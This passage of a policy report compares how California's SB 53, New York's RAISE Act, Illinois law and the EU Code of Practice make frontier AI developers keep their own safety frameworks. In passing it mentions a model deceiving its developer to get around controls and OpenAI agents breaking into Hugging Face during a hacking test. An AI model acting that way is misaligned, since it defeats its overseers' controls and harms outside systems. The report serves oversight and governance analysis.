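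These promises are easy to make, and outsiders cannot tell how well the companies keep them. Boeing's staff had a confidential reporting portal but doubted that it was anonymous. In a small specialist team, it may be obvious who wrote a report even if the software hides the author's name. A low number of reports could mean either that the company follows its framework or that people are afraid to complain.

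A channel for reporting breaches also works only if someone recognises a breach. The staff on call on June 27 had investigated the alert and given their advice, and may have seen no breach to report. OpenAI had no rule requiring staff to report a model's unusual behaviour to people with the authority to stop the work. The company now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, how severe each is, and who can order a pause. It acknowledges that these incidents do not always fit its existing safety and security categories, which may be why the earlier warnings did not reach the right people.

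OpenAI could let outsiders test the new system by publishing how many severe alerts its staff receive, how often they pause the work, and how often they dismiss the alert within the 30 minutes. An assessor could then recheck a random sample of the dismissals. If most were justified, that would be good evidence that staff follow the new rule even when it interrupts an expensive training run.

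## What the law requires and which gaps it closes

OpenAI voluntarily adopted its new rule on pausing work after severe alerts, and it can drop the rule. Laws in California, New York and the EU turn some such promises into legal duties. The American laws are strongest against a developer that breaks a precise promise, and they do little about vague promises or ineffective tests. EU law does more about ineffective tests, but the EU regulator could not impose penalties until August 2026.

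### The main clauses

California's SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers" (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). These are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments (text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

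The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the Code of Practice describes one way to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to find another way to show that it does.

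| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties under the Act since August 2, 2025; penalties since August 2, 2026 |
| Own framework | Write, publish, implement and comply with one | The same, and describe it "in detail" | Adopt and implement one that is "state-of-the-art" |
| Changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Keep a log of how and why the text changed; send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
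| False statements about compliance | Banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable | The same | Fines under the Act for misleading the AI Office |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage severe risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No clause | Non-retaliation listed as one sign of a healthy risk culture |
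| Outside evaluation | Describe how the company uses it | The same | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The higher of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, under the Act |

### Broken promises and false statements

Before 2026, a developer that skipped a promised test risked little more than embarrassment. In California it now also risks a fine, because SB 53 makes it a violation for a developer not to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine.

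The good-faith exception protects honest and reasonable statements, but not a developer's failure to follow its framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI could have sincerely believed that its framework did not require the extra safeguards. If a court read the framework differently, OpenAI's statements might be lawful even though releasing the model violated the law.

SB 53's ban on false or materially misleading statements may also help when a company keeps two frameworks, a voluntary policy and a document written for regulators. The company could argue that it has a duty to comply only with the document for regulators. But the ban covers statements about how it manages catastrophic risk wherever it makes them, so misdescribing how it follows its voluntary policy could break the law even if ignoring that policy is legal. Prosecutors could also argue that the voluntary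 policy is itself a framework, since SB 53 defines one broadly as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older, general laws, so it may not settle either point.

Legislators softened both American laws before they took effect. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*. A later analysis by the committee lists other changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million and the good-faith exception. In New York, the amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

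The EU's maximum fine is much larger. For a company that earned at Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 rate for a full year, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. Even with a one-in-ten chance of detection, a fine of that size would outweigh the $26 million cost of delay in the earlier example, though a fine of a tenth of the maximum would fall slightly short. The European Commission says its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that it may use its powers where these are not enough. The fine also applies only to breaches of the AI Act, so a developer that broke a promise in its own framework but still met the Act might owe nothing.

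### Changes, incidents and staff reports

SB 53's rule on changes would not have prevented the revisions that look most like weakening. A developer can loosen its framework, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. The law does not require the justification to be good. Anthropic explained its 2025 footnote on insiders before it released Claude Opus 4, which is more than SB 53 would have required. xAI would have had to explain why it dropped outside testing of its safeguards, if its draft had counted as a framework.

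The Code's requirement that a framework be "state-of-the-art" gives the EU a reason to object to a weaker version. At least every 12 months, a signatory must also review whether it followed its framework and list any instances where it did not, with reasons. Anthropic's list of four shortfalls in 2024 was roughly this kind of review. The Code does not require signatories to publish the results.

California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, and nobody was hurt. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53 would depend on whether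 the agents had deceived the company and how much danger the deception revealed. The Code fits the attack much better because it has developers report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

Much of what companies report will stay confidential. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but the public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a records request. From January 2027 the state will publish yearly reports with anonymised totals, so readers may learn how many incidents developers reported but not which companies had them.

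Whistleblower protection can reveal what the reports omit. California protects a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that the company has violated SB 53, which includes breaking the company's own framework. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous channel for disclosures, update the employee each month on the investigation, and share disclosures with its directors every quarter.

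Under SB 53, "covered employee" includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer outside that group who sees a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The law also doesn't require anyone to speak up. The Boeing designees who kept worrying results inside the company, and the OpenAI staff who let the test continue in June, may have thought they had nothing to report. In the EU, people who work with AI developers can report violations through a tool run by the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

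### Tests that do not work

The two American laws require a developer to describe how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators. Neither law ensures that the tests are good. A company could put its biology questions to a model that refuses to answer them and still comply fully, as long as its framework described this method honestly.

The Code requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could. That would have ruled out the early tests that Anthropic ran without step-by-step reasoning or repeated attempts. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. Developers must also give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads them might notice that the model had refused every question.

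Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception deserves scrutiny because the company runs the search itself. The company must explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

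This requires officials who can tell a good test from a poor one. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and paying them far more than governments usually do. Even with inspectors, legal powers and decades of experience, the FAA did not understand MCAS until after the first crash.

### Illinois, Congress and the White House

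Illinois went further than California and New York on audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law's section on frameworks, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). That section includes the developer's duty to follow its own framework. New York first passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

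To keep auditors honest, a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the final vote barred developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and barred fees that depended on the result. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. In the signed law, the developer also redacts the report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. METR learned from unredacted examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and an Illinois official who sees only a redacted report could miss a similar finding.

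Federal law could still displace all three state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a court or Congress would have to act. As of July 2026 there was no federal statute. A bipartisan draft from two members of Congress would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers.

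The White House has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. Companies signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. Meta has not signed the EU Code, but the accord may bring it audits a year before Illinois requires them. A company that misses the accord's deadline would not be breaking the law, however.

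### Five gaps and what the laws do about them

The table compares the laws' answers to the five ways in which a developer's practice can part from its framework.

| What the developer does | California and New York | What Illinois adds from 2028 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not take a promised step | A fine; California also protects some staff who report it | A yearly audit by a firm the developer chooses | The developer reviews its own adherence; the AI Office can ask for records |
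| Takes the step in a way that does not serve its aim | Almost nothing | Little, since the audit is about compliance | Standards for tests, samples of results and outside evaluators |
| Reinterprets the text when a decision is due | A court can decide, if the Attorney General sues | The auditor may challenge the reading | Developers agree to read the Code in light of its purpose and to keep track of key decisions |
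| Changes the text to fit the practice | It must publish a reason within 30 days | Nothing more | The new text must still be state of the art |
| Writes a thinner document for the regulator | Misleading statements about either document are illegal | Nothing more | Minimum content for the document the AI Office receives |

New York may end up requiring more than its column shows, because the office in charge of the RAISE Act can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. For instance, it could ask developers to send it every framework they have, including voluntary ones.

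### Why a vaguer plan can be safer for the firm

A duty to follow one's own plan can make developers with specific plans easier to penalize than developers with vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to "run the biology test in the 14 days before every release", and another promises to "run appropriate tests where practicable". Both release a model without running the test. The first has broken its framework and can be fined, while the second can say the test was not practicable that week.

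The difference grows with the number of promises. If the first developer makes 20 precise promises for each of six releases a year, it has 120 promises to keep. If it accidentally breaks 3 percent of them, it commits 3.6 breaches. With half of those detected and a $1 million fine for each, it would pay $1.8 million a year on average. The second developer would pay nothing for the same behavior. The fines would be trivial for a large company, but each would bring bad publicity, and a lawyer who reviews the framework before publication can remove the risk by changing "will" to "may".

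SB 53 does little to prevent vague frameworks. A framework must cover ten subjects, from thresholds to the security of unreleased models, but a developer could try to cover each in a vague paragraph. The words "in detail" in New York's law give its officials a better argument for rejecting such a document, and the Code requires "measurable" risk levels.

It is too early to say how strongly developers have responded to this incentive. Google DeepMind and xAI softened their wording in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. In the framework it wrote for the new rules, OpenAI hedged its promise to use risk tiers, but this may be because it did not know how to define tiers for every danger.

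Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, is a prominent defender of legislative restraint on this issue. He opposed California's more demanding 2024 bill but, according to TechCrunch, praised SB 53's drafters for their "respect for technical reality". The main argument for letting firms decide what their frameworks contain is the one Coglianese and Crum make, that developers know more than regulators about which tests are right. If every developer also has to publish its plan, outsiders can compare the plans and criticise the weak ones. In a 2024 article for Time, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that developers publish their safety cases, among other things, so that outsiders could examine them.

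One objection to relying on publication is that it exposes a weak plan but not weak compliance with a good one. Critics could see the word "may" in xAI's framework, but not the alert that OpenAI's staff received in June. Another objection is that embarrassment puts little pressure on developers once all of them are vague, because none looks worse than its rivals. Bank regulators similarly trusted firms' own models, but later set minimum values for the estimates.

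These replies are a stronger argument against letting firms check their own plans than against letting them decide what the plans contain. Ball seems to accept part of this. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would receive some protection from lawsuits over misuse by customers. Developers could still design their own tests while someone else decided whether the result was good enough.

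### New York City's audit law for hiring tools

New York City has already tried to make companies publish audits of AI. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants in the city must have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not set a passing score for the audit.

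In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so at most one employer in 20 had visibly done what the law requires.

The other employers have not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and leaves each employer to decide whether its tool does. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have concluded that its recruiters make the real decisions, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. Employers also have a reason to post nothing, since an audit that shows a large gap between groups could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation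 is at most $500.

The State Comptroller's office had better access and found poor enforcement. It reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints and had received two in two years. The city's hotline had also misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so few are likely to complain.

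The laws on frontier AI avoid part of this problem. They cover a handful of very large companies, and New York State will publish a list of those that have filed the required statement, so an absent company will stand out. But whether a model is covered depends on how much computing power the developer used, which outsiders usually cannot see, so a missing report could again mean either a violation or an exempt model. SB 53 directs a state agency to review the definitions every year and asks it to prefer ones that outsiders can verify.

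### Ways to close the remaining gaps

Requiring minimum content would remove some of the incentive to be vague. A law could require developers to name their tests in each framework, state when they will run them, and identify who can stop a release. Stelling and colleagues' scores show that many developers could improve just by copying one another's best practice. The main drawback is rigidity. METR (2025) has published a template for a framework based on the Code, which saves work for developers starting from scratch. But a template also makes it easier to produce a complete-looking document without much thought, as oil companies did when their plans for the Gulf of Mexico included protecting walruses, which do not live there. The law should therefore require the details needed to check whether developers keep their promises, and let developers choose their methods.

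An outside body could write the standard, as in American accounting, where a private organisation, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules and a government agency enforces them. Boeing's history supports this approach, because the company could not rewrite the FAA's design rules. However, a standards body for AI would be slow and would need experts, many of whom work for the developers. Edelman's account of how employers came to define compliance with discrimination law suggests that developers could come to define compliance with the standard. The body would also need reliable funding. The accounting board depended partly on voluntary contributions until 2002, when Congress gave it a compulsory fee from listed companies. The greatest difficulty is that evaluators, unlike accountants defining revenue, do not yet agree on how to measure a dangerous ability. A body could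 start with narrower matters, such as how to record a test so that a second team can repeat it.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine having an outside reviewer check whether a company follows its own framework. This requires no agreement on what a good framework contains. They expect such reviews to increase compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but warn that they can create security risks, cost money and damage the company's reputation. They offer options from minimal to comprehensive, so a developer could start with a small review. Such reviews are needed because neither OpenAI's embedded assessments nor METR's reviews of Anthropic cover whether the company follows its framework. They are weakest where the framework is vague, since a company that promises "appropriate" tests will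 usually pass. Illinois would therefore get more from its audits if it also set minimum content for frameworks.

The Gujarat experiment supports having someone other than the firm choose the auditor, paying auditors centrally, and rechecking their work. New York's RAISE Act already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, and the state could use a similar charge to pay auditors it assigns. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, random assignment might send a team that knows little about the developer's systems, and some teams would have conflicts of interest. A state could instead approve a short list of auditors and assign one from it for two or three years at a time. The law would also have to require the developer to give the auditor access, because otherwise the auditor would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

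A law could also slow down changes that weaken a framework. It might require 60 days' public notice, or keep the old version in force for any model already in testing. Either rule would have applied to Anthropic's footnote on insiders if testing of Claude Opus 4 had begun by then, as it almost certainly had. But a company may then be stuck with a bad rule. OpenAI was right to stop relying on its flawed method of retesting models after adding safeguards, and keeping it for another 60 days would have helped nobody. People will also disagree about which changes weaken a framework, as they could over Anthropic's revised threshold for biological weapons. A regulator could waive the delay for a company that shows its new rule is at least as protective. Even so, a cautious company may never make a promise that is hard to withdraw.

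Access to internal records has the broadest support in the evidence. Investigators needed Boeing's emails to learn about the ten-second test, and researchers found the bias in German banks' risk estimates only by pooling loan data from many banks. The AI Office can already demand documents and fine a developer that supplies incomplete or misleading ones, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories must keep track of key risk management decisions so they can show them to the office on request. In California, SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of what they publish for five years, but gives the state no routine right to read it. The Attorney General has to investigate first, and he accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation.

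Access creates risks that a legislator should plan for. A regulator that holds details of a model's weaknesses becomes a target for spies. Staff who expect officials to read their messages may write less down or look less hard for problems, as in Coglianese and Lazer's example of the firm that is better off not planning. A narrow right of access would reduce both problems. Officials could inspect test logs, alerts and release decisions at the company's offices without taking copies. A developer that found and reported its own breach could face a lower penalty than one that waited for an inspector to find it.
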